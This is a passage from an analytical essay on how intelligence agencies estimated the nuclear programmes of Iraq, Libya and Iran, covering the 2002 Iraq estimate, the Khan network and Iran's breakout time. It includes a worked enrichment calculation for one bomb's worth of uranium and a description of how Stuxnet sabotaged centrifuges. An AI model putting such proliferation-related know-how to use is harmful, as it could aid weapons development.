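If the later dates are right, the American forecast was between two and six years too late, and the British one was off by at most two years. But the dates are guesses about a programme that the war cut short, and its scientists were bad at meeting deadlines. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him.

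Saddam then put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge of the programme. In autumn 1990 Kamil told him that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons, but Braut-Hegghammer writes that this was untrue. A foreign spy in Saddam's office would have heard this false claim from the man running the programme.

### A countdown with no starting date

The surprise of 1991 influenced American estimates for more than a decade, and Iraq's behaviour gave analysts more reason for suspicion. Kamil had ordered officials to hide the programme's documents and equipment from inspectors, and Iraq made fuller disclosures only after he defected to Jordan in 1995, when there was little left to find. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart it had decayed ever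 since.

For most of the 1990s the agencies were fairly careful. They believed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a bomb once it restarted work, and they said repeatedly that they had no firm evidence of a restart. But in October 1997 they admitted that they could not tell whether Iraq had restarted, so their estimate, though reasonable, was of little use. Iraq might already have enough material if it had restarted in 1991, but could not have enough before 2002 if it had not restarted at all.

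Analysts lost their best source when UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A year later they still had no specific evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but they noted that it now had more opportunity to work in secret. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps towards a restart. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy.

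### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it within weeks. They had never before produced one devoted to Iraq's unconventional weapons, according to the Senate intelligence committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

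In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They expected it to have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own fissile material, or within several months to a year if it could get the material abroad. They also believed that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents and had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. They said it had some biological agents ready for use and mobile plants for making more, and that most parts of its biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

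The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a restarted nuclear programme, no stockpile of biological weapons, no mobile plants for making them, and no substantial stock of chemical weapons. The agencies were right about little except that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit. The Robb–Silberman commission's letter to the president, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

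The aluminium tubes were the main evidence for the nuclear judgement. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for the rotors, or spinning parts, of centrifuges. All the agencies agreed that 25,000 centrifuges with tubes of that size could make enough uranium for about two bombs a year. The Department of Energy, where the government's centrifuge experts worked, replied that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. In 1996, Iraq had declared to inspectors that it had rockets with tubes of the same size and alloy. But the US Army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

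The dispute was about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes, but evidence of what they could be used for was repeatedly treated as an answer. CIA officials told policymakers that everyone agreed the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, which was true but did not show that Iraq meant to use them that way. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a likely cover story.

The tubes were for rockets, though their manufacturing tolerances had seemed too tight for such a crude weapon. The Iraq Survey Group traced the tight tolerances partly to engineers who feared the head of Iraq's military industries. Under pressure to fix the rockets' poor accuracy quickly, the engineers tightened the specifications without finding out what was causing it. Foreign analysts are unlikely to have guessed this, but the Energy Department's experts reached the right conclusion anyway.

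The germ-weapons judgement rested heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who supplied virtually all the information about the supposed mobile plants and had made it up. German intelligence restricted access to him, and the only American who had met him came away doubtful. Analysts in Washington worked from American summaries of German summaries of what he had said. His claims fitted what they already believed, and they set aside overhead photographs that seemed to contradict one of his most important claims. After the estimate came out, serious doubts about him spread inside the agencies, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003.

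The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, refused to join the nuclear judgement. It believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was probably making at least a limited effort to get them, but it saw no compelling case that Iraq had a full programme. It agreed with the Energy Department that the tubes were not evidence of one, and it declined to predict when Iraq would complete "activities it does not now see happening". Oddly, the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and nobody pressed its analysts to explain how Iraq would make a bomb without the tubes.

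INR was the most accurate of the agencies on the nuclear question, but even it did not suggest that Iraq had stopped. The shorter version that the CIA published, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted INR's dissent from the opening judgement. The agencies had written in the secret text, "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts". The public version changed this to "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts".

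### Absence as evidence of concealment

In 1990 analysts had seen no coordinated programme and concluded that an Iraqi bomb was many years away. By 2002 they again saw very little, but concluded that Iraq was hiding the rest. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had led a small team studying the 2002 failure for the CIA, calls this overlearning. Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that people who have recently made a serious mistake take great care not to repeat it and are then likely to make the opposite one.

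Allowing for concealment is sensible, but it makes a search that finds nothing less informative. Suppose an analyst thinks it 70% likely that a country has a secret programme. If a search would miss such a programme half the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 54%. If a search would miss it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 69%. An analyst who assumes near-perfect concealment therefore has almost no way of learning that no programme exists.

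American analysts came close to that position. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searching by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile germ plants "are well hidden". Analysts thought Saddam let inspectors back in partly because he was confident he could fool them. At the United Nations, Powell played intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. He presented them as proof of deception, though a government trying to comply could have given the same orders. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but Jervis finds that the analysts treated continuing deception as a fact without recent exposed examples, and never asked what evidence would show that the weapons were gone. The Robb–Silberman commission concluded that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

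Saddam made their task harder. He wanted to convince the United Nations that he had disarmed, so that it would lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to suspect that he had not. Few outsiders were looking for such a policy, which Jervis considers self-defeating even with hindsight. Other suspicious behaviour had stranger causes. Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Saddam resisted unlimited inspections partly because he thought the Americans would use them to locate and kill him.

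Good sources might not have settled the matter. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work, so another senior Iraqi could have sincerely told a foreign intelligence service that the weapons existed. One apparent source was Naji Sabri, the foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. According to the political scientist Joshua Rovner, in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), Sabri reported that Iraq had no mobile plants for making biological weapons and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build even a crude warhead with imported material. Jervis writes that accounts of what Sabri said disagree, and that senior American officials took his reports as strong confirmation of what they already believed.

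Kamil had given a clearer hint years earlier when, after defecting, he told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard that he had said the opposite. Jervis can't explain why analysts paid so little attention to Kamil's actual statements.

### Reasonable but overconfident, or pushed?

Jervis thinks the central inference was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme once, and was obstructing inspectors even though this risked his overthrow. The true explanation would have sounded absurd, and nobody proposed it at the time, including opponents of the war. Jervis thinks better analysts would still have concluded that Iraq was probably pursuing banned weapons, but they would have been much less certain and franker about how little direct evidence they had. He writes that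 the evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

The Robb–Silberman commission agreed that the starting suspicion was fair, but thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth by testing their sources and admitting what they did not know. The tubes are evidence for the commission's view, since American specialists had assessed them correctly before the war and their colleagues overrode that assessment. Jervis's defence is more convincing for chemical weapons, because Iraq had a long record of making and using them and had failed to account for old stocks.

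Others put more weight on politics. Rovner argues that analysts had suspected small hidden stocks for years but were candid about their ignorance until mid-2002, when the White House and Downing Street began to use intelligence to win over a doubtful public. Leaders rarely had to demand a particular answer, because they made clear which one they wanted by asking the same questions repeatedly.

His most persuasive evidence is the upper estimate of 500 tons of chemical agents. No earlier estimate had exceeded 100 tons, and the increase was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not on any new information. Rolf Ekeus, the former chief of the UN inspectors, recalls in the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* that by 1991 they had already found that large quantities of stored Iraqi nerve agent had lost most of their potency.

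The commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts all told it that pressure had not changed their judgements. Their denials prove little, because people often don't know why they believe something and may rather admit to an honest mistake than to giving in to pressure. Jervis offers better evidence that the analysts believed what they wrote. The CIA adopted its view of the tubes in spring 2001, before there was much pressure, and Curveball's reports began in 2000. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes. American analysts also resisted heavy pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, which they would be unlikely to have done if they were simply writing to please.

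Politics helps to explain why the agencies expressed their belief in Iraqi weapons so firmly, though it probably did not create that belief. Jervis accepts that the political atmosphere encouraged excessive certainty and discouraged second thoughts.

Less certain intelligence might not have prevented the war. A civil court can decide a case on a claim that is only more likely true than false, and a government willing to attack on a one-in-ten chance that Iraq had the weapons would have attacked on Jervis's more cautious estimate too. President Bush later said that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about the weapons, and Jervis believes him, at least about the period after winter 2001–2. But many politicians supported the war because they thought the weapons were real. The Carnegie Endowment concluded more broadly that the world's three best intelligence services had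 not provided accurate enough information to justify acting without an imminent threat.

The agencies had one more chance to correct themselves when inspectors returned in late 2002, found nothing at a supposed major germ-weapons site, and saw the aluminium tubes being used in rockets. Neither American nor British analysts reconsidered their estimates. Some may have thought the inspectors were visiting the wrong places, but Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, comes close to Rovner here. He suggests that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers had realised the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had more or less stopped doing serious work on the question. When one officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior told him the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had or hadn't said.

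## Libya: exposed through its suppliers

Libya was buying centrifuge parts in 2002, when American agencies wrongly believed that Iraq was doing so. American and British intelligence knew about Libya's purchases because they had penetrated the smuggling network that sold the parts. They built a largely accurate picture of what Libya owned, and their evidence helped persuade its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. But American analysts had also judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, although it had not finished connecting even a set of nine centrifuges.

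### What Libya bought

The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to the IAEA's final overview of the Libyan programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan made his first offer in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned it down because the country did not have the people or industry for such a project. In 1991 Libya bought drawings and some parts for a basic centrifuge, the L-1. Its officials thought they had paid too much, and a UN embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

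Libya went back to Khan in 1995. Through his network it ordered centrifuges, including a more advanced model called the L-2, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. It also ordered the pipework to connect the centrifuges into a cascade, in which each machine passes slightly richer gas to the next. The L-2 parts and equipment came through companies and middlemen in 13 countries. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

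The 2008 overview and an earlier report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), show how little of this Libya could use:

| Item | Ordered | Delivered by December 2003 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Not stated | 20 complete, and parts for 200 more without rotors or magnets | Single machines tested, no cascade finished |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | 2 complete, and many parts but no rotating ones | Parts still boxed and unopened |
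| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | In storage |
| Weapon design | Not stated | Documents | No sign of any work on them |

A centrifuge's rotating parts are the hardest to make, because they have to spin at very high speed without breaking apart. Libya had machine tools and 38 tons of special steel, presumably to make its own. Its engineers had taken courses abroad in welding, machining and gas handling, but by Libya's account nobody had given them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

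Libya also could not make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, but the conversion plant it bought from a Japanese company in 1986 arrived without instructions and without the section that would have made the gas. A finished plant of 10,000 centrifuges would soon have used up the 2 tonnes of hexafluoride from Khan.

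Libya told inspectors that it had never checked whether the weapon documents were credible. This surprised the IAEA, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but the agency visited universities, factories and missile workshops and found no evidence to the contrary.

### Inside the network

James Lawler, who led the CIA's operation against Khan, described it in an interview reported in Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). His teams set up front companies that seemed to sell sensitive equipment and waited for the traffickers to approach them. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on this. The CIA also sabotaged centrifuge equipment, using methods it had developed with American national laboratories. Sabotage may explain some of Libya's trouble, but Libya's own centrifuge work had failed throughout the 1980s, before Lawler's operation began.

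The agency also had recruits inside the network. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, an interview with the journalist Douglas Frantz, mentions a Swiss machinist whom a CIA officer recruited with drinks, dinners and blackmail. By 2000 the agencies knew that Khan was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya, and they later learned that he had also supplied a weapon design.

Outsiders without such sources saw far less. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related* technologies describes how a Swiss family gave Libya centrifuge data and training while staying "all but invisible". The IAEA had a safeguards agreement with Libya from 1980 but began investigating the secret work only after Libya announced it. Israel had strong reasons to watch Libya closely, but its intelligence services also missed the programme, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported by Israel National News.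 The inquiry also found that the United States and Britain had hidden what they knew from Israel.

The CIA had to decide how long to watch Khan's network before acting. Stopping a shipment might show Khan that someone had betrayed him, and the rest of the network could then regroup, but he would go on selling while the agency waited. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) quotes George Tenet, the CIA's director, as saying that the agency had to resist acting on the first "shred of intelligence" so that it could eventually remove the whole network. Frantz thinks the CIA waited much too long and calls it addicted to information instead of action.

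Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, defends the timing in Libya's case but accepts that Iran clearly benefited from Khan's trade. Some of the harm was also irreversible. The IAEA later found that members of the network held electronic centrifuge and weapon designs, which anyone could copy.

Waiting did little harm in Libya itself, because Libya could not use what it received. But the agencies did not know that when they let parts through, and they estimated that Libya might be only a few years from a bomb.

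### The talks of 2003

On 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam. They wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, decided to test the offer in secret through their intelligence services, and Stephen Kappes of the CIA led the American side.

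The Libyans made concessions slowly, according to Tobey's account, which is based partly on interviews with the negotiators. In April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that it would give up its programmes but said nothing about letting anyone check. Meetings in May and August brought no progress on that point. In September, Gaddafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file", then grew angry at the mention of inspections and said only that "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

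That autumn the agencies learned that a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With German and Italian consent, they had it brought to the Italian port of Taranto by 3 October. Officials there removed five large containers holding thousands of parts, which the ship's papers listed as "used machine parts". They missed a sixth container, also full of L-2 components. It reached Libya the following March, and the Libyans reported it to the IAEA themselves.

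A British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence on 7 October, and a team of American and British experts arrived on 19 October. The Libyans still withheld a good deal, especially about the nuclear work. In late November Kappes and his British counterpart showed the Libyans more of the evidence. During a second visit, in the first half of December, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme and that Khan had supplied weapon design documents. It renounced the programme publicly on 19 December, after six hours of argument in London over the wording and a telephone call from Blair to Gaddafi.

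### Why Gaddafi gave up the programme

Officials immediately disagreed about what deserved the credit. The Arms Control Association reported that an American spokesperson thought the seizure might have influenced Gaddafi, while a senior American intelligence official said it had not triggered his decision because talks were already under way. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, credited six or seven years of diplomacy.

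Libya had reasons to want a deal before the seizure. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes that Libya had offered to discuss its nuclear programme in the 1990s. Supporters of a deal told Gaddafi that ending sanctions on the oil industry would revive the economy. They also wanted a guarantee that the regime would survive, which they did not get. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American pressure on Libya, argues that the United States first had to drop its aim of overthrowing Gaddafi, because he had no reason to give in to a government that meant to remove him whatever he did.

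The war in Iraq may have hurried Gaddafi. Robert Joseph, who led the American side at the talks in London, sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein three days earlier weighed heavily on the Libyans. Libyan officials resented this explanation and pointed out that their contacts had begun before the invasion.

Sanctions and diplomacy best explain why Libya started talking, because it approached the British more than six months before anyone stopped the ship BBC China. Intelligence better explains why Libya disclosed so much. For half a year it had offered to disarm, but without proper checks. Within two weeks of seeing the evidence from the ship, it let foreign experts in. Export controls contributed less visibly, by forcing Libya to rely on poor suppliers.

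Even then the disclosure was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the interim government found several hundred hidden munitions filled with mustard agent.

### An accurate list and a bad date

The presidential WMD Commission, which harshly criticised the intelligence on Iraq, called the work on Libya "for the most part" a success. It compared what the intelligence agencies had believed before December 2003 with what inspectors then found. The agencies had correctly identified most of Libya's nuclear equipment, its supplies of ore concentrate and hexafluoride, and the programme's key people. There were some surprises, which the commission discussed only in its classified report. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Libya had disclosed a programme more advanced than previously thought.

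Analysts' record on Libya's other weapons was mixed. They thought Libya had made at most about 100 tons of mustard agent, and it declared about 24. They put its stock of chemical bombs at about 1,000, but it declared more than 3,500 unfilled munitions. Nobody found the small germ-weapons programme that most analysts expected.

Intelligence agencies were much less accurate about when Libya could have a nuclear weapon than about its equipment. Before 1999, analysts had regarded Libya as an "inept bungler" without the industry or trained scientists to build a bomb. Then reports of new purchases began to arrive. In 1999, analysts estimated that Libya could have a weapon as early as 2015, and in December 2001 they moved the date to 2007, assuming foreign help. In 2004, after the inspections, the agencies concluded that 2007 had been unrealistic.

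The commission praises the analysts for reconsidering their old view, but much of that view was right, including that Libya lacked the skills to build a bomb. Reports that Libya was buying equipment did not show that it had gained those skills, but the analysts had treated buying parts as equivalent to being able to use them. The commission blames this partly on poor training and partly on the volume of reports about purchases. Spies in a smuggling network can see what a customer orders and when it leaves the factory, but they may learn little about what happens after delivery.

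The analysts gave 2007 only as the earliest date Libya could have a weapon, and the CIA warned that "significant technical challenges" could delay it. But the formal estimates included no judgement of when Libya would probably have one, so policymakers had little information beyond an alarming date.

Libya struggled to use the equipment it received, according to Braut-Hegghammer. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, leaving few people able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. The country trained too few scientists and engineers and hired foreigners to fill the gaps. When instruments broke, nobody knew how to repair them, and staff left others in their packaging for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear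 weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she adds that laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be growing, because some employees stayed away to avoid the commute and others had taken second jobs.

No list of purchases would have revealed any of this. An analyst would have needed a source among the Libyan engineers, or at least someone who could see whether they came to work and opened the crates. Counting a rival's AI chips could mislead in the same way, even if every chip were traced. However, a chip is a finished product, and most countries that can afford thousands of them also have engineers who can run them.

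Seeing the equipment did not immediately settle how close Libya had been to a bomb either. After the announcement, Al Bawaba's *UK officials say Libya was closer to nuke bomb* quoted a British official who thought Libya was "well on the way" to a weapon. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had just visited a site where the equipment was "still in boxes", and he thought the programme was at an early stage. Yet he called an interviewer's suggestion that Libya had been about five years from a bomb "in the ballpark", according to a transcript published by the Acronym Institute. That would have put a bomb at around the end of 2008, only a year or two later than the American date that the agencies soon abandoned.

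Libya's own leaders gave the same figure. Saif al-Islam and Matuq, the head of the nuclear programme, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from a bomb, an estimate she considers clearly unrealistic. They may have exaggerated Libya's progress to make their concession look larger. But she found that Gaddafi, like Saddam, had no realistic idea of how long a bomb would take, so the regime may have believed the figure.

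Libya was unusually easy to penetrate through its suppliers because it could make little for itself. Even so, the agencies needed years of work, recruits inside a private smuggling business and the cooperation of several governments. The commission doubted that the agencies were well placed to do it again.

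## Iran: watched closely, with its timeline in dispute

A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran years before it equipped Libya, and Iran had engineers who could get the centrifuges working. From 2003 IAEA inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium, while American and Israeli spies learned enough about the programme to sabotage it. By 2025 governments broadly agreed on how much enriched uranium Iran held, but they still disagreed about whether it meant to build a bomb and how soon it could. That June Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a bomb.

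### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed a secret nuclear site near Natanz, which it described as a fuel factory. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group in Washington, used commercial satellite pictures to identify the site as a probable enrichment plant. By several accounts, American agencies were already watching it. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant designed for about 1,000, and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran later admitted it had been working on centrifuges since 1985.

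American, British and French intelligence watched Iran build its next plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near the city of Qom, for several years before the public learned of it. American officials said they needed that time to be confident that the tunnels were for enrichment. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently after learning that it had been discovered, and four days later the three governments announced what they knew. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

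Keeping quiet protected the spies' sources, but it also meant their knowledge could not deter anyone, because a government that thinks nobody has seen its plant has no reason to stop building it.

### The 2007 estimate

In 2005 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they published the main judgements of a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. It opened by stating, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003.

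A footnote explained what "nuclear weapons programme" meant. It covered weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a usable bomb, along with any secret enrichment. It did not cover the enrichment at Natanz, which Iran had by then declared and was expanding. The agencies were less sure about what had happened since 2003:

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted the programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure | High |
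| Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open | Moderate to high |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran could probably make enough enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |

The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. INR, the State Department bureau that had dissented on Iraq, thought Iran was unlikely to have enough uranium for a weapon before 2013.

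Critics objected that the opening sentence misled readers, because Iran was still openly enriching uranium, the slow part of making a bomb. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators two months later that he would have worded the document differently, and that the part of the work Iran had halted was perhaps the least significant. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had limited his military options, because he could not explain bombing a country whose weapons programme his own agencies had declared inactive. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, replied that his team had written it for officials who already knew about Natanz and had not expected it to become public.

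Some critics also suspected that analysts embarrassed by their mistakes on Iraq had overcorrected. But the agencies had new evidence, reportedly including notes in which Iranian officers complained about the halt, and spent months checking whether Iran had planted it.

The judgement about 2003 has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. Israel interpreted the record differently after it stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The archive described a plan for five warheads, and Albright argues that in 2003 Iran broke the effort into smaller, better hidden pieces instead of ending it. In both accounts the large programme stopped and some of its people kept working, but the accounts differ on whether Iran was preserving the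 option to build weapons or still carrying out a plan to build them.

### Forecasts of an Iranian bomb

Public forecasts go back more than thirty years, and Iran had still not tested or declared a weapon by December 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament | Iran able to make a bomb in three to five years | Iran had no working cascade until 2006 |
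| January 1995 | American and Israeli officials quoted by *The New York Times* | A bomb in about five years | No bomb by 2000 |
| November 2007 | American intelligence agencies | Enough enriched uranium possible between 2010 and 2015 | Iran gained the capacity in that period but did not use it |
| January 2011 | Meir Dagan, retiring head of Israel's Mossad | No bomb before 2015 | Correct |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu, as prime minister | Iran could finish the middle stage of enrichment by mid-2013, then need months or weeks for a bomb's worth | Iran kept its stock below his limit |

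The forecasts of the 1990s predicted dates that were too early, since Iran then lacked the machines. The later forecasts are harder to judge, because they concern what Iran *could* do and because governments acted on them. Sanctions, sabotage and a 2015 agreement all changed the outcome the forecasters were trying to predict.

Netanyahu paired his 2012 forecast with a red line, telling the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20% to make a bomb after further enrichment. Inspectors already published the size of that stock every three months, so both sides could see how close Iran was to the limit. Iran stayed below it and turned part of the material into reactor fuel. This is one of the better cases for tying a threat to a quantity everyone can measure, although sanctions and the prospect of talks were also restraining Iran.

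### Sabotage with a floor plan

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had been damaging centrifuges at Natanz. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted creating the worm, but David Sanger of *The New York Times* described in 2012 how they made it. They first planted software that mapped the plant's control systems and sent the results home. They then tested the attack on centrifuges of the same basic type, including some that Libya had surrendered.

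Stuxnet spread widely but did damage only where it found particular industrial controllers and motor drives. Part of its code matched the arrangement at Natanz, where centrifuges ran in cascades of 164. Stuxnet briefly drove the motors up to 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the rotors break, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop. Another part played recordings of normal readings to the operators, who could not work out why centrifuges were failing.

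Albright's institute estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Yet Iran's monthly output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010. American officials claimed that the Stuxnet worm had set Iran back by up to two years. That is hard to reconcile with the rising output, though Iran might have expanded faster without the worm.

Even so, few attackers have known a foreign industrial site so well. Under MAIM, quietly degrading a rival's training run would require similar knowledge of its computers. Sabotage can also provoke the target. In April 2021, two days after an attack widely blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far above any level it had reached before.

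### Working out breakout time

Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country starts with and the capacity of its centrifuges. The 2015 agreement limited both so that Iran would need about a year to make one bomb's worth of uranium. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. In early 2023 a Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

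The IAEA's last figures before the June 2025 strikes are enough for the calculation. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, gives them as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% and 125 cascades containing more than 20,000 centrifuges of several types.

1. **Product.** The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the lighter kind, as roughly enough for one bomb. In weapons-grade uranium, taken here as 90% uranium-235, that comes to 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kilograms.
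2. **Feed.** Centrifuges divide the 60% material into a richer product and a poorer waste. If the waste is still 20% uranium-235, one bomb uses up 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 48.6 kilograms of the stock, leaving 20.8 kilograms of waste. The whole stock would supply nine bombs. The IAEA's usual figure of ten assumes that almost no uranium-235 goes to waste.
3. **Work.** Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Each kilogram of uranium has a value V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235, and the work is the value of product and waste minus the value of the feed. Here that is (27.8 × 1.758) + (20.8 × 0.832) − (48.6 × 0.081), or about 62 units.
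4. **Time.** Iran's cascades averaged about 160 machines. If each machine were an IR-6, an advanced Iranian model, and did about 5 units of work a year, one cascade would do 800 units a year. It would need 62 ÷ 800 of a year, or four weeks. Ten such cascades would need about three days.

Starting from natural uranium, the same bomb would take more than 5,000 units, so Iran had about 1% of the work left. Counting centrifuges had therefore become less useful by 2025. With a stock like this, a single undiscovered cascade could finish the enrichment in a month, plus the time its operators needed to rearrange the pipes.

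The calculation covers only the enriched gas, which Iran would still have to turn into metal, shape, and surround with explosives that compress it evenly. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026 that before the strikes American agencies had estimated Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb. Almost all of that time was for building the weapon, which inspectors could not measure. CNN had reported in June 2025 that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. Both figures can be right, since a crude device is much easier to make than a missile warhead, but a president deciding how long to wait could reach very different answers from them.

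The breakout calculation also doesn't cover whether Iran's leaders would decide to build a bomb. AI has no equivalent formula, not even a partial one like this.

### June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians had begun to talk more openly about wanting a bomb. Trump said she was "wrong", according to ABC News.

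The IAEA had been investigating undeclared Iranian nuclear work for most of the time since 2002, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). In its May 2025 report, the agency said that Iran's explanations for nuclear material at undeclared sites were not technically credible. But Rauf, who once headed the IAEA's verification and security policy, points out that the agency found no credible sign of a current, organised weapons programme.

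Israel made the opposite case when it began bombing on 13 June. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps towards weaponisation that it had never taken before, and could have a weapon within a year or even a few months. Israeli officials said that scientists had been secretly working on weapon components. The dispute was over the purpose of that work, since the sum above supports the figure of nine bombs. Research on detonators or explosives could be the start of a bomb or a way to shorten the work in case Khamenei ever asked for one, and American agencies thought he had not decided.

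*The New York Times* reported during the fighting that American intelligence officials expected Iran's leaders to move towards a bomb if the United States attacked Fordow or Israel killed Khamenei. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

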